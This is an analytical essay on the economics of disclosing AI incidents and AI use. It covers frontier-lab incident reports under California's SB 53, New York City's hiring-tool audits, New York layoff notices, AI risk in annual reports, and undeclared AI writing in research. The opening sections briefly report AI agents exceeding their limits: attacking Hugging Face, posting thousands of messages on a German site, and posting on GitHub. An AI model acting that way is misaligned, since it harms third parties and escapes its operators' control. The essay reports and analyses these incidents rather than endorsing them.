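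When OpenAI acknowledged the German incident on September 5, it said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and it promised a framework within weeks. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had looked for an OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. Its *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on one.

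OpenAI published the framework on September 16, along with further cases of misalignment. According to Euractiv, the framework is an internal process for reporting incidents faster. It could help with events like the German one, which may have no clear legal deadline. Publishing it also commits OpenAI to a practice that journalists can check.

However, its legal force is limited. If OpenAI added the same promises to the safety framework it must publish under SB 53, California could seek penalties when the company broke them. This gives every developer a reason to make modest promises in its official framework and put more ambitious ones elsewhere.

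### Why companies disclosed anyway

These disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic are puzzling because, without an enforceable penalty for nondisclosure, a company does better on average by staying silent unless discovery is certain. In July, California's law probably did not require a report, and the Commission could not yet impose fines. The companies must have seen some other advantage in disclosing or some other disadvantage in staying silent.

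Fear of discovery best explains OpenAI's timing. In three cases, an outsider made the incident public before OpenAI spoke. Hugging Face had records of the attack, had contacted law enforcement and suspected a frontier developer when OpenAI came forward. OpenAI acknowledged the German incident one day after Reuters reported it, and commented on RubyGems only after outside researchers had published their findings. Its disclosure about the model that posted on GitHub fits this pattern less clearly, although a public post also leaves evidence for others to find.

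Fear of discovery encourages disclosure only if being found out is worse than confessing. If admitting the Hugging Face attack cost OpenAI $20 million and the chance of exposure was 80%, being caught concealing it would have to add more than $5 million in reputational damage for disclosure to be cheaper. If the chance of exposure was only 10%, it would have to add more than $180 million. Reputation can therefore explain why a company discloses promptly when an angry victim has the logs, and why it stays silent for weeks when the only trace is on a dormant German website.

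Disclosing an incident can also earn some goodwill. After OpenAI came forward, Delangue said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. A break-in also shows customers and investors how capable a model is, which may offset some of the embarrassment. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, raised the possibility that the disclosure was partly marketing. That is hard to test, and it fits poorly with OpenAI's silence about the German website, where thousands of posts by agents also showed considerable ingenuity.

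Companies may also have disclosed incidents to gain influence over future laws. OpenAI made its proposals for SB 53 a month after its disclosure, when it could cite that experience. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had already supported Illinois's bill, according to the Daily Herald. But a company can support a law without revealing its own failures, so this was probably a secondary reason. It explains the companies' willingness to discuss policy better than it explains the timing of their disclosures.

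Safety norms probably explain some of the disclosures that fear of penalties cannot. Anthropic appears to have disclosed its three attacks before any outsider exposed them. If the official quoted on July 31 was right, both companies also informed the Commission before it had the power to fine them. The Future of Life Institute notes that major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had earlier signed an agreement to share information about serious vulnerabilities and threats. Self-interest could also explain each of these facts. The Commission was about to gain that power and would remember which companies had been open, and after the Hugging Face case other victims had reason to check their logs for signs of an AI developer.

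Employees also made it riskier for companies to stay silent. More than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local, so executives could not count on everyone keeping a secret. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger to the authorities. The law defines an incident slightly more broadly for those employees than for companies, because it includes theft of a model's weights that causes only property damage.

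The known cases can't show how often companies disclose incidents, because an incident becomes known only when a company reveals it or an outsider finds it. OpenAI's conduct suggests that voluntary disclosure depends heavily on who else knows about the incident. Because disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI also decided which weeks METR and Redwood could examine, and May was not among them.

### Reports that outsiders cannot count

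Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so nobody outside the state government can count them. The lack of public reports doesn't mean that developers have filed none. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. She also said that none of the frontier companies had met its incident thresholds when the legislature passed it, so a low number of reports would not be surprising.

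From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. A count of zero would be as ambiguous as a single company's silence, and could also mean that developers had decided their incidents did not qualify. A count of five would not show whether five companies had each reported one incident or one company had reported all five, unless the office could reveal this without identifying anyone.

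By early December 2026, no authority appears to have penalized a developer for failing to report an incident under SB 53 or the AI Act, and California does not appear to have changed its definition of a critical safety incident. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats evolved. But the yearly review it requires covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature would have to amend the law to change which incidents developers must report.

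## New York's rules on AI in hiring and layoffs

California keeps frontier AI incident reports confidential, but outsiders can count much of what employers disclose under two New York rules on the ordinary use of AI. The totals are close to zero. New York City requires employers that screen job applicants with certain software to publish a yearly bias test of that software. New York State asks employers that announce mass layoffs whether automation contributed.

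### Which hiring tools the city's law covers

The city passed Local Law 144 in December 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. The law applies to "automated employment decision tools" that employers use in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the definition: a process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer with such a tool has three duties:

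- **Audit.** An independent auditor must test the tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity.
- **Publication.** The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website.
- **Notice.** The employer must tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days before using it, including which characteristics it assesses.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20% and 15%, and the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can keep using the tool, but it has to publish the 0.75. A rejected woman's lawyer may be able to use that figure in a discrimination suit, so publishing it can cost the employer much more than the audit.

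Fines start at $500 for a first violation and rise to as much as $1,500 per violation per day, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). If the city counted every day of a year as a violation, the fines would total $546,500. With a 10% chance of detection, a penalty of that size makes disclosure worthwhile if disclosing costs the employer up to about $61,000.

Under the department's rules, a tool counts as assisting or replacing human decisions, and so falls under the law, only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. For example, the law covers a tool if the employer gives its score a weight of 40%, the interview 35% and references 25%. If the employer changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, the law no longer covers the tool, although it may still rank women lower.

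Few recruiters use explicit weights. Most glance at a score, read a résumé and form an impression, so the employer can sincerely say that the score was one factor among several. That claim is weaker if recruiters open only the 50 highest-scoring applications out of 1,000, because the software alone has then rejected the other 950. But outsiders can't see which applications recruiters opened. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion to decide whether the law covers them "unfettered". If an employer's lawyers think there is a 50% chance that the law covers its tool, the highest disclosure cost it will accept falls from about $61,000 to about $30,000.

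Some employers may also not know which of their software includes AI. In *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, Cunningham and Witt (2026) advise companies to look for AI features in ordinary office software as well as in recruiting products.

Other states require disclosure under different conditions. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation to use AI for covered employment decisions without telling employees, although it has postponed its rules on how to notify them. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notice when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. That could include a score that counts for less than the interview, but employers will have to judge what is substantial.

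### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and recorded what a job applicant would encounter. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The students couldn't tell how many of the 391 employers had a duty to publish an audit, so these figures don't show how many broke the law. If half of them used software that the law covers, about 9% of those had posted an audit. If only 20 used it, the share was 90%. If the students found no audit, the employer may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, may have posted the audit where they missed it, or may be breaking the law. The title *Null Compliance* refers to this problem.

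The difference between the two counts means that at least five employers had posted an audit but no notice that the students could find. An employer that publishes an audit has more or less conceded that the law applies, so a missing notice is better evidence of a violation than a missing audit. But the employer might have sent its notices directly to candidates.

The low numbers probably aren't due to poor searching, since *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a separate count of only 19 audits in the law's first six months. Still, disclosures that trained students struggle to find won't help many applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an article about the student investigation, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use them.

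The published audits are also unlikely to represent hiring software in general. An employer that has privately tested its tool and found a ratio of 0.95 loses little by publishing it, but one that found 0.6 has a strong reason to conclude that its recruiters make the decisions and that it therefore doesn't have to publish an audit. The average of the published ratios would then make the tools in use look fairer than they are.

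### How the city looked for violations

The city has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that. She said the department had not received many complaints about the law and would continue its "education-first approach".

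A lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance with this law. Applicants learn about a hiring tool mostly from the notice, so an employer that gives no notice also makes the people most likely to complain less likely to do so. Unlike an injured worker, who knows there was an accident, a rejected applicant may not suspect that software was involved.

In December 2025, after an audit, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective. Auditors had called 311, the city's information and complaint line, to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that 311 staff told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

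The auditors also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed, where it had found one problem. They found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data, and how companies had posted the results. Some companies may have had more than one, and nobody has established that each one broke the law. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the department would have missed many defective audits.

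All 32 companies came from lists by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers known to have published audits, so neither review could find an employer that had wrongly published nothing. Choosing companies this way also gives employers a reason to post nothing and stay off the lists, because posting a flawed audit may attract an inspection.

The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm offers employers help with these audits, the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints and check whether companies renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that didn't depend on complaints. Those two steps would have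 done the most to reach employers that publish nothing.

Enforcement may have become more of a threat in 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the department. The department soon sued a food delivery company and won more than $2.2 million in civil penalties from an employment agency. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), published in April, lists no case under Local Law 144 among these early actions. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) named algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's priorities and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. The department also has a bigger budget and a new research division. Employers therefore have reason to think detection is more likely, but no case from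 2026 under the hiring law appears to be public, so they have no example of the penalties that would follow.

### The question on layoff notices

US federal law requires many employers to warn workers and the authorities before a mass layoff. New York's version applies to companies with 50 or more employees, half the federal threshold, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*. Employers normally file the notice at least 90 days ahead. In March 2025 the state added a checkbox for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" was a reason for the job cuts. Employers that tick it must then name the technology, such as AI or robots, in a second menu, according to Entrepreneur.

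After a little more than a year, over 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to National Law Review. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), published December 3, also reports that no notice had cited AI in the year since the change. This may be the same count rather than a newer one.

If automation had contributed to layoffs at 5% of companies and all of them answered truthfully, the probability that none of the 160 would tick the box would be 0.95^160, or about 0.03%. The probability would be about 4% if the share were 2%, and 20% if it were 1%. So either automation contributed to layoffs at no more than 1% or 2% of companies, or some employers left the box empty when they should have ticked it.

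National figures make the first possibility look doubtful. Giella cites a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, in which employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The 2026 figure was 21% of all cuts. But Challenger's count measures something different from New York's. Challenger counts jobs, so a few large employers can account for much of the total, and New York's count probably ends before many of the 2026 announcements.

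AI may have been a minor cause of the layoffs in New York. A company that needs fewer clerks because of AI can leave jobs unfilled when people quit, which doesn't require a layoff notice. Executives may also exaggerate AI's role in public, since investors would rather hear about efficiency than falling sales. In that case, Challenger's figure is too high, and the employers that left the box empty answered truthfully.

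Fear of bad publicity could also explain why no notices attributed layoffs to AI. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) quotes the company's chief executive, Sarah Rodehorst, on the "real reputational risk" of blaming a layoff on AI. An employer might therefore credit AI when speaking to shareholders but omit it from its notice to the state. The labor department could test this by comparing the forms with what executives told investors about the same layoffs.

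The wording also leaves room for honest disagreement. A company that cuts 100 marketing jobs to pay for data centers hasn't replaced anyone with automation, but AI is plainly part of the reason for the cuts. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs Guardian HR, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state explains what counts and whether answering is mandatory.

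The risk to an employer of answering wrongly is also unclear. Even a definite penalty would be hard to enforce, because often only a few managers know the reason for a layoff. Suppose admitting AI's role would cost a company $500,000 in bad publicity, and the state has a 1% chance of proving that it left the box empty improperly. If getting caught brought the same bad publicity, the fine would have to be $49.5 million for hiding AI's role to cost as much, on average, as admitting it. The zero in New York therefore shows what employers answer when they see little risk in saying no, not how they respond to penalties for silence.

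California may be a useful comparison. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on September 30, 2026, which requires layoff notices from July 2027 to disclose when AI or other automated technology caused the cuts. The state will publish a summary every quarter. The law doesn't change the existing penalty provisions for layoff notices, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Connecticut began requiring similar information in October 2026.

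New York's legislature has passed a broader bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to tell the state each year how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August. Yearly reports could include jobs that companies never fill, which layoff notices don't cover.

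In Congress, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. According to Giella, the bill would require businesses and federal agencies to report layoffs linked to AI to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Both bills remain proposals.

### Whether employers give up the tools

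An employer that wants to avoid disclosing a hiring tool can stop using it, give it a smaller role, or keep using it as before and deny that the law applies. These choices affect applicants very differently, but outsiders can't tell which one the employer made, because it publishes nothing in any of the three cases.

The evidence on giving up AI comes from a survey experiment in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2022). Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand American managers to read different information about regulation. One group read about a general law like the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make large firms assess their AI systems and disclose their use. Others read about rules from the agency that oversees their industry, about existing law on accidents, labor and civil rights, or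 about a privacy law like California's. The managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the following year, from zero to ten or more.

The average answer was about 3.4 processes. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* found that all four kinds of information lowered this number compared with a control group, but it shows the size of the drop only in a chart. The trade-off between concern about ethics and plans to adopt AI was stronger in small firms, and it appeared in healthcare and retail but not in the car industry. Most of the four kinds of information also led managers to shift two to three percentage points of a hypothetical AI budget toward planning, mainly away from training staff and buying software from vendors.

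The experiment suggests that regulation makes managers more hesitant, but it is weak evidence that disclosure rules do. Only the general law it tested centered on assessing and disclosing AI systems. Managers also scaled back their plans when reminded of laws already in force, so they may have been reacting to any mention of legal trouble. They were also describing intentions, with nothing at stake, before ChatGPT made AI an everyday office tool. Competitive pressure to use it is surely greater now. A better test would compare purchases of hiring software in New York City and in similar cities before and after July 2023.

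The evidence that employers deny their tools are covered by the rule is circumstantial. The rule's definition makes denial easy, and few audits have been published, but that would also be true if few employers used such tools. The case that employers change how they use a tool to avoid coverage is weaker still and rests on the incentive the rule creates.

That incentive may be strong. In the earlier hiring-tool example, the software saved an employer $30,000 a year and disclosure cost $50,000, so the employer didn't use the software. Now suppose the employer can keep $24,000 of the savings by giving the software's score no more weight than the interview. It can also use the tool as before and deny that the law applies. If the city finds out, the employer has a 50% chance of losing that argument and paying a $546,500 fine.

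| Response | Yearly gain if disclosure costs $50,000 | Yearly gain if disclosure costs $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tool and disclose it | −$20,000 | $26,000 |
| Stop using it | $0 | $0 |
| Give the score less weight | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Deny that it counts, 1% chance of detection | about $26,800 | about $27,200 |
| Deny that it counts, 10% chance of detection | about −$2,300 | about $2,300 |

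When detection is unlikely, denial is the employer's best choice whether disclosure costs $4,000 or $50,000. If the city raises the chance of detection to 10% and disclosure still costs $50,000, the employer gives the score less weight instead of disclosing. That may be an improvement if recruiters use more of their own judgment, but nobody then has to test the software for bias. Disclosure becomes the best choice only when it costs little and detection is fairly likely. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.95 may well face a cost as low as $4,000. One with a ratio of 0.6 probably faces a far higher cost, so stronger enforcement alone would tend to lead to more audits of the tools that treat applicants most equally.

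## AI use in company annual reports and research papers

None of the 160-odd New York employers that filed layoff notices ticked the box blaming AI, yet most of the largest American companies now list AI as a risk in their annual reports. Such a general warning commits a company to very little compared with ticking the box, which ties AI to particular lost jobs. Scientists behave more like the New York employers, in that few disclose that they write with AI, although many do so and most leading journals require them to say so.

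### When investors can sue over an omission

Listed US companies file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the SEC. One section describes the business, and another, "Risk Factors", must cover the most significant risks. The SEC can punish a company for leaving out something its rules require, but investors who sue usually have to prove more than the omission.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's main rule against securities fraud, over a company's failure to disclose required information unless the omission makes something the company did say misleading. A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquids in bulk, especially high-sulfur fuel oil. According to Inside Class Actions' *Supreme Court Rejects Pure Omission Claims Under SEC Rule 10b-5* (2024), a UN agency adopted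 a regulation in 2016 that threatened this business from 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss it in its filings. Investors sued after the market for the oil declined in 2018.

Suppose a lender's AI has approved $40 million of loans it should have refused. If the annual report never mentions the AI or the quality of the loans, investors can't sue under this rule. If the report warns that the AI "could" make costly errors, investors can argue that this was a half-truth, because the errors had already happened. The SEC penalized Unisys for the same kind of half-truth about cyberattacks. Powell (2024) points out in *Pure omissions cannot support private securities fraud claims without misleading statements* that the SEC can still act against the silent lender if SEC rules required disclosure. Investors can also sue over required facts missing from a registration statement, the document a company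 files before selling new securities to the public.

The ruling makes saying nothing safer for a company than giving a partial account, at least against private lawsuits. By itself, that should have led companies to write less about AI.

### More warnings but few details

Companies have written much more about AI. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, tracks the large US companies in the S&P 500 index. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched over 30,000 filings from more than 7,000 US companies. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 British annual reports.

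| Reports | Share that mentioned AI as a risk |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 companies | 12% in 2023, 83% in 2025 |
| All US companies that file a 10-K | 4% for 2020, 43% for 2024 |
| UK listed companies | 2.8% in 2020, 41.2% in 2025 |

The 83% figure comes from a Conference Board press release, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (PR Newswire, 2026). The group's earlier figure for 2025, based on filings available by mid-August, was 72%. According to CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025), the group's definition of AI includes robotics and automation, so some of these warnings may concern factory machines.

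Jaworski and Sutton also graded how informative the warnings are. A boilerplate passage could appear in any company's report, such as a warning that AI is changing quickly and might affect the business. A moderate passage names an area of risk, such as regulation, but not how the harm would arise or what the company is doing about it. A substantive passage is specific about both. Their example is a company that has allocated £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a set date.

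In 2025, 643 British reports mentioned AI risk. The warnings were mostly boilerplate in about 11% of these reports, moderate in 78.5% and substantive in 10.4%. Reports with substantive warnings made up 4.3% of all reports that year. Many more companies now give vague warnings, but the substantive share of reports with warnings has stayed near 10% since 2023, so companies have not become vaguer. These grades are approximate, because the line between moderate and substantive is a matter of judgment and only one person labeled the passages used to check the model.

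Very few companies reported actual harm. The model found possible cases in seven of the 9,821 reports. Jaworski and Sutton read the passages and found that only four reports described an incident that AI had caused.

Stricter rules may lead more companies to warn about AI risk. On London's Main Market, 55.6% of reports in 2025 mentioned using AI and 57.8% mentioned AI risk. On AIM, which has smaller companies and lighter governance rules, 30.4% mentioned using AI but 6.4% mentioned the risk. AIM companies also have fewer lawyers and less scrutiny from investors, so the rules may explain only part of the difference.

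### Why a vague warning pays

National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive". A warning helps a company argue later that investors knew about the danger. US law also gives companies a safe harbor from investors' lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings.

Suppose a general paragraph about AI costs $2,000 in legal fees and lowers the chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit by one percentage point. The paragraph saves $100,000 on average, so even a company that barely uses AI should include it. Naming a faulty system might save another $100,000 but cost $1 million in lost business, so the company leaves that out. Like a bank's needless reports, the general paragraph is defensive over-reporting, but it only adds a few sentences to a document the company has to file anyway.

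Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the filings of 50 companies closely and found generic wording in every group. The largest technology companies tended to attribute AI's harms to misuse by others rather than to their own systems. None of the 50 warned that AI would displace workers, though 8.5% of the British reports in 2025 mentioned effects on the workforce.

### Exaggerated claims

Companies also mention AI to impress investors, which adds to the number of mentions. The section where a mention appears is a rough guide to whether it is promotional or defensive. For 2024, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 26% of US companies mentioned AI under Risk Factors but not in the Business section, and 7% did the reverse. By subtraction, about 17% mentioned it in both. So roughly half of the companies that mentioned AI in either section mentioned it only under Risk Factors.

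Mentions of AI in the Risk Factors section of an annual report are more likely to be defensive, although a company that uses no AI may still mention it there because it could be a target of AI-assisted fraud. Mentions in the Business section are more likely to be promotional, but many only describe a product. Counting mentions does not show which claims are true.

The SEC calls exaggerated claims about AI "AI-washing". In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to predict which investments would do well, but it did not have that technology. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. In 2025 the SEC brought a case against Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, over misleading statements about its AI product.

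These cases punish false statements, so a company can reduce its risk by making fewer claims about its own AI while still warning about AI in general. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that the SEC's scrutiny may help explain why more companies now describe AI as a risk than as part of their business. But the share that mentioned AI in the Business section doubled, from 12% for 2020 to nearly 25% for 2024, so any deterrent effect was probably modest.

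### How to estimate AI use in research papers

Outsiders can seldom check whether a company uses AI the way it says it does. Research papers are easier to check because AI use leaves traces in the text.

Language models use some words more often than people do. Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of the abstracts (paper summaries) that people write and in 11% of those that AI writes. If it appears in 3% of this year's abstracts, AI probably wrote about 20% of them, because 80% of 1% plus 20% of 11% is 3%. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, apply this reasoning to all the adjectives in a group of abstracts and look for the mixture of human and AI text that best fits how often those adjectives appear. The method comes from earlier work. Liang et al. (2025) also used it and estimated AI use at up to 22% for computer science papers.

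The method estimates the share of AI text in a group of papers but can't identify which papers contain it. It also can't distinguish an author who had AI polish the grammar from one who had it write the whole abstract.

He and Bu studied 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had a policy on AI, and nearly all of these policies allowed authors to use AI if they declared it. AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy, which isn't surprising, since the policies rarely prohibited it.

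A better test is whether authors declared their use of AI. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found declarations in 76 (0.1%). The share rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but by then about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that declared it.

That ratio overstates how many authors broke a rule. Some of the papers appeared in journals without a policy, and others may have appeared before their journal adopted one. A few journals also collect declarations in cover letters or submission forms, which readers never see. Still, about two thirds of the journals had policies, and those journals published about two thirds of the declarations. If they also published about two thirds of the papers, their policies made little difference to how often authors declared AI use.

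### What cancer researchers declared

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) used a detector that scores individual texts. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran it on 46,500 abstracts submitted to the AACR's ten journals between 2021 and 2024. To estimate its false-positive rate, they used 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT existed, and the detector wrongly flagged 40 of them (0.22%).

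In 2024 the detector flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts, or 23%. At the earlier error rate, about 26 of those would be mistakes. It flagged 10% of methods sections.

*AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that fewer than 25% of authors declared their AI use when they submitted a manuscript, although the journals required it. In the first half of 2025, the detector flagged 36% of 7,177 manuscripts, while authors declared AI use in only 9% of all submissions. Even if all those declarations were for flagged manuscripts, three quarters of the flagged manuscripts had no declaration.

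The rate of roughly one in four is still about ten times the rate He and Bu found. The fields and methods differ, but the way authors declare AI use may also matter. The cancer journals collected declarations at submission, whereas He and Bu counted statements in published papers, and authors may be more willing to disclose AI use to an editor than to every future reader.

Some authors may also not think they have anything to declare. AACR's *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025) require a statement if AI produced new text in a meeting abstract, but they allow authors to use AI to revise or translate their own writing. An author who accepts a paragraph rewritten by AI can reasonably wonder whether it counts as new text. The detector can't resolve this because it doesn't distinguish text that AI generated from text that AI edited or translated.

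### Penalties for undeclared AI use

Researchers quoted in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) often described disclosure as an honor system because nobody verifies it. The most detailed public accounts of enforcement come from machine learning conferences, which review and publish papers much as journals do in other fields.

ICLR (2026), which received 19,525 valid submissions, required authors to disclose any use of language models and threatened to reject papers if authors didn't disclose extensive use. Because AI detectors can be wrong, it acted only when the people overseeing reviews found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. In practice, it caught authors largely by searching for references to publications that don't exist, so an author who relied heavily on AI but checked the references ran little risk of being caught.

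NeurIPS (2026) went further in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes, and they had to state how they had used it. The organizers ran a detector on all 969 submissions and rejected 178. In 22 of those cases, the detector had flagged at least half of the paper and the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. Otherwise, the detector normally had to flag at least 80% of a paper for it to be rejected. The lower threshold therefore penalized nondisclosure, and authors had reason to take it seriously because the organizers checked every paper.

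The evidence against these authors was strong but not perfect. Audits had put the detector's false-positive rate below 0.1%, and none of 159 conference papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, scored 50% or higher. But the organizers' own tests of permitted and forbidden uses relied on only ten samples of text. Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and the organizers gave their authors a chance to prove from earlier drafts that they had followed the rules.

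Conferences also punish reviewers. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken AI rules they had agreed to follow.

### What disclosure costs in trust

Authors may stay silent because they expect readers to think less of them. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested that fear in 13 experiments on work ranging from data analysis to art. Participants consistently trusted people and organizations less if they disclosed using AI. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, puts the number of participants at more than 5,000 and gives three of the effects:

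- Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after they disclosed using AI.

Glessmer (2025), in *Currently readin Schilke & Reimann (2025) on “The transparency dilemma”*, reports that the grading experiment also included a professor who had help from a teaching assistant. Students trusted that professor more than the one who used AI, so the loss of trust wasn't just a reaction to delegating the work. Trust also fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked the result, and it still fell when disclosure was mandatory.

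Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use. Suppose disclosure lowers readers' trust in an author by 20% and exposure lowers it by 30%. Disclosure is then the better choice only if the chance of exposure is at least two thirds. If the chance is 10%, exposure would have to reduce trust by 200%, which is impossible. So when detection is unlikely, authors need a reason to disclose beyond fear of losing readers' trust, such as honesty or the threat of rejection. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI*, Schilke and Reimann similarly say that the threat of exposure can motivate people to comply if the organization enforces its policy strictly.

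Not disclosing AI use doesn't fully protect an author, because readers may suspect it anyway. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed research abstracts to 69 people with machine learning expertise. They told some participants how each abstract had been written and asked the others to guess. Participants could not reliably tell which abstracts involved AI, but they tended to give higher ratings to those they thought a person had written. Even so, they rated abstracts that AI had edited above those that a person or AI had written alone. The sample was small and all the participants had used language models, so other readers may react differently.

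These results apply only partly to companies. Schilke and Reimann included investment funds and firms' advertisements, so the loss of trust isn't limited to individuals. But an author who discloses AI use bears the loss personally, while a company spreads it among managers and shareholders. Investors may also welcome a company's use of AI, as the cases of AI-washing suggest, whereas few readers admire a scientist for having AI write a paper.

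Video games are a closer comparison because the online store Steam requires developers to disclose AI use. According to *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026), developers got no credit for disclosing AI-generated sound if players also saw signs of AI in the artwork. Players treated these developers as if they had been caught hiding their use of AI.

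## Designing a duty to report AI incidents and AI use

Researchers seldom declare AI use that nobody can check, and OpenAI was quickest to admit an incident when the victim already had the logs. A legislature drafting a reporting duty can change what others are able to check. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams, railroads and pesticides, and sorted the design choices into seven dimensions: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report.

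The goal of a reporting system affects most of the other choices in its design. A government may want to learn from incidents or to hold companies accountable for them. Wei and Heim found few systems that do both, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. For example, a voluntary program meant for learning will get few reports if companies expect fines.

### What would make a report worthwhile

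Take again the incident that costs a developer $2 million to reveal, with a $1 million penalty for silence and a 10% chance of coming out unreported. The developer stays silent. Lawmakers can raise the penalty, raise the detection probability, or spare reporters part of the cost. If *w* is the share of the cost they spare, a company that minimizes cost reports when

(1 − *w*)*C* ≤ *q*(*C* + *F*).

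| Change | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $300,000 |
| Penalty of $18 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Detection probability of two-thirds | $2 million | $2 million |
| Reporters spared 85% of the cost | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Detection probability of 30%, and reporters spared 55% of the cost | $900,000 | $900,000 |

Each of these changes would have to be extreme to work alone. An $18 million penalty is 18 times California's maximum, and nobody is likely to discover two-thirds of the incidents inside a private laboratory. The combination in the last row is more realistic, but it still depends on a trigger clear enough that the company has little doubt it must report.

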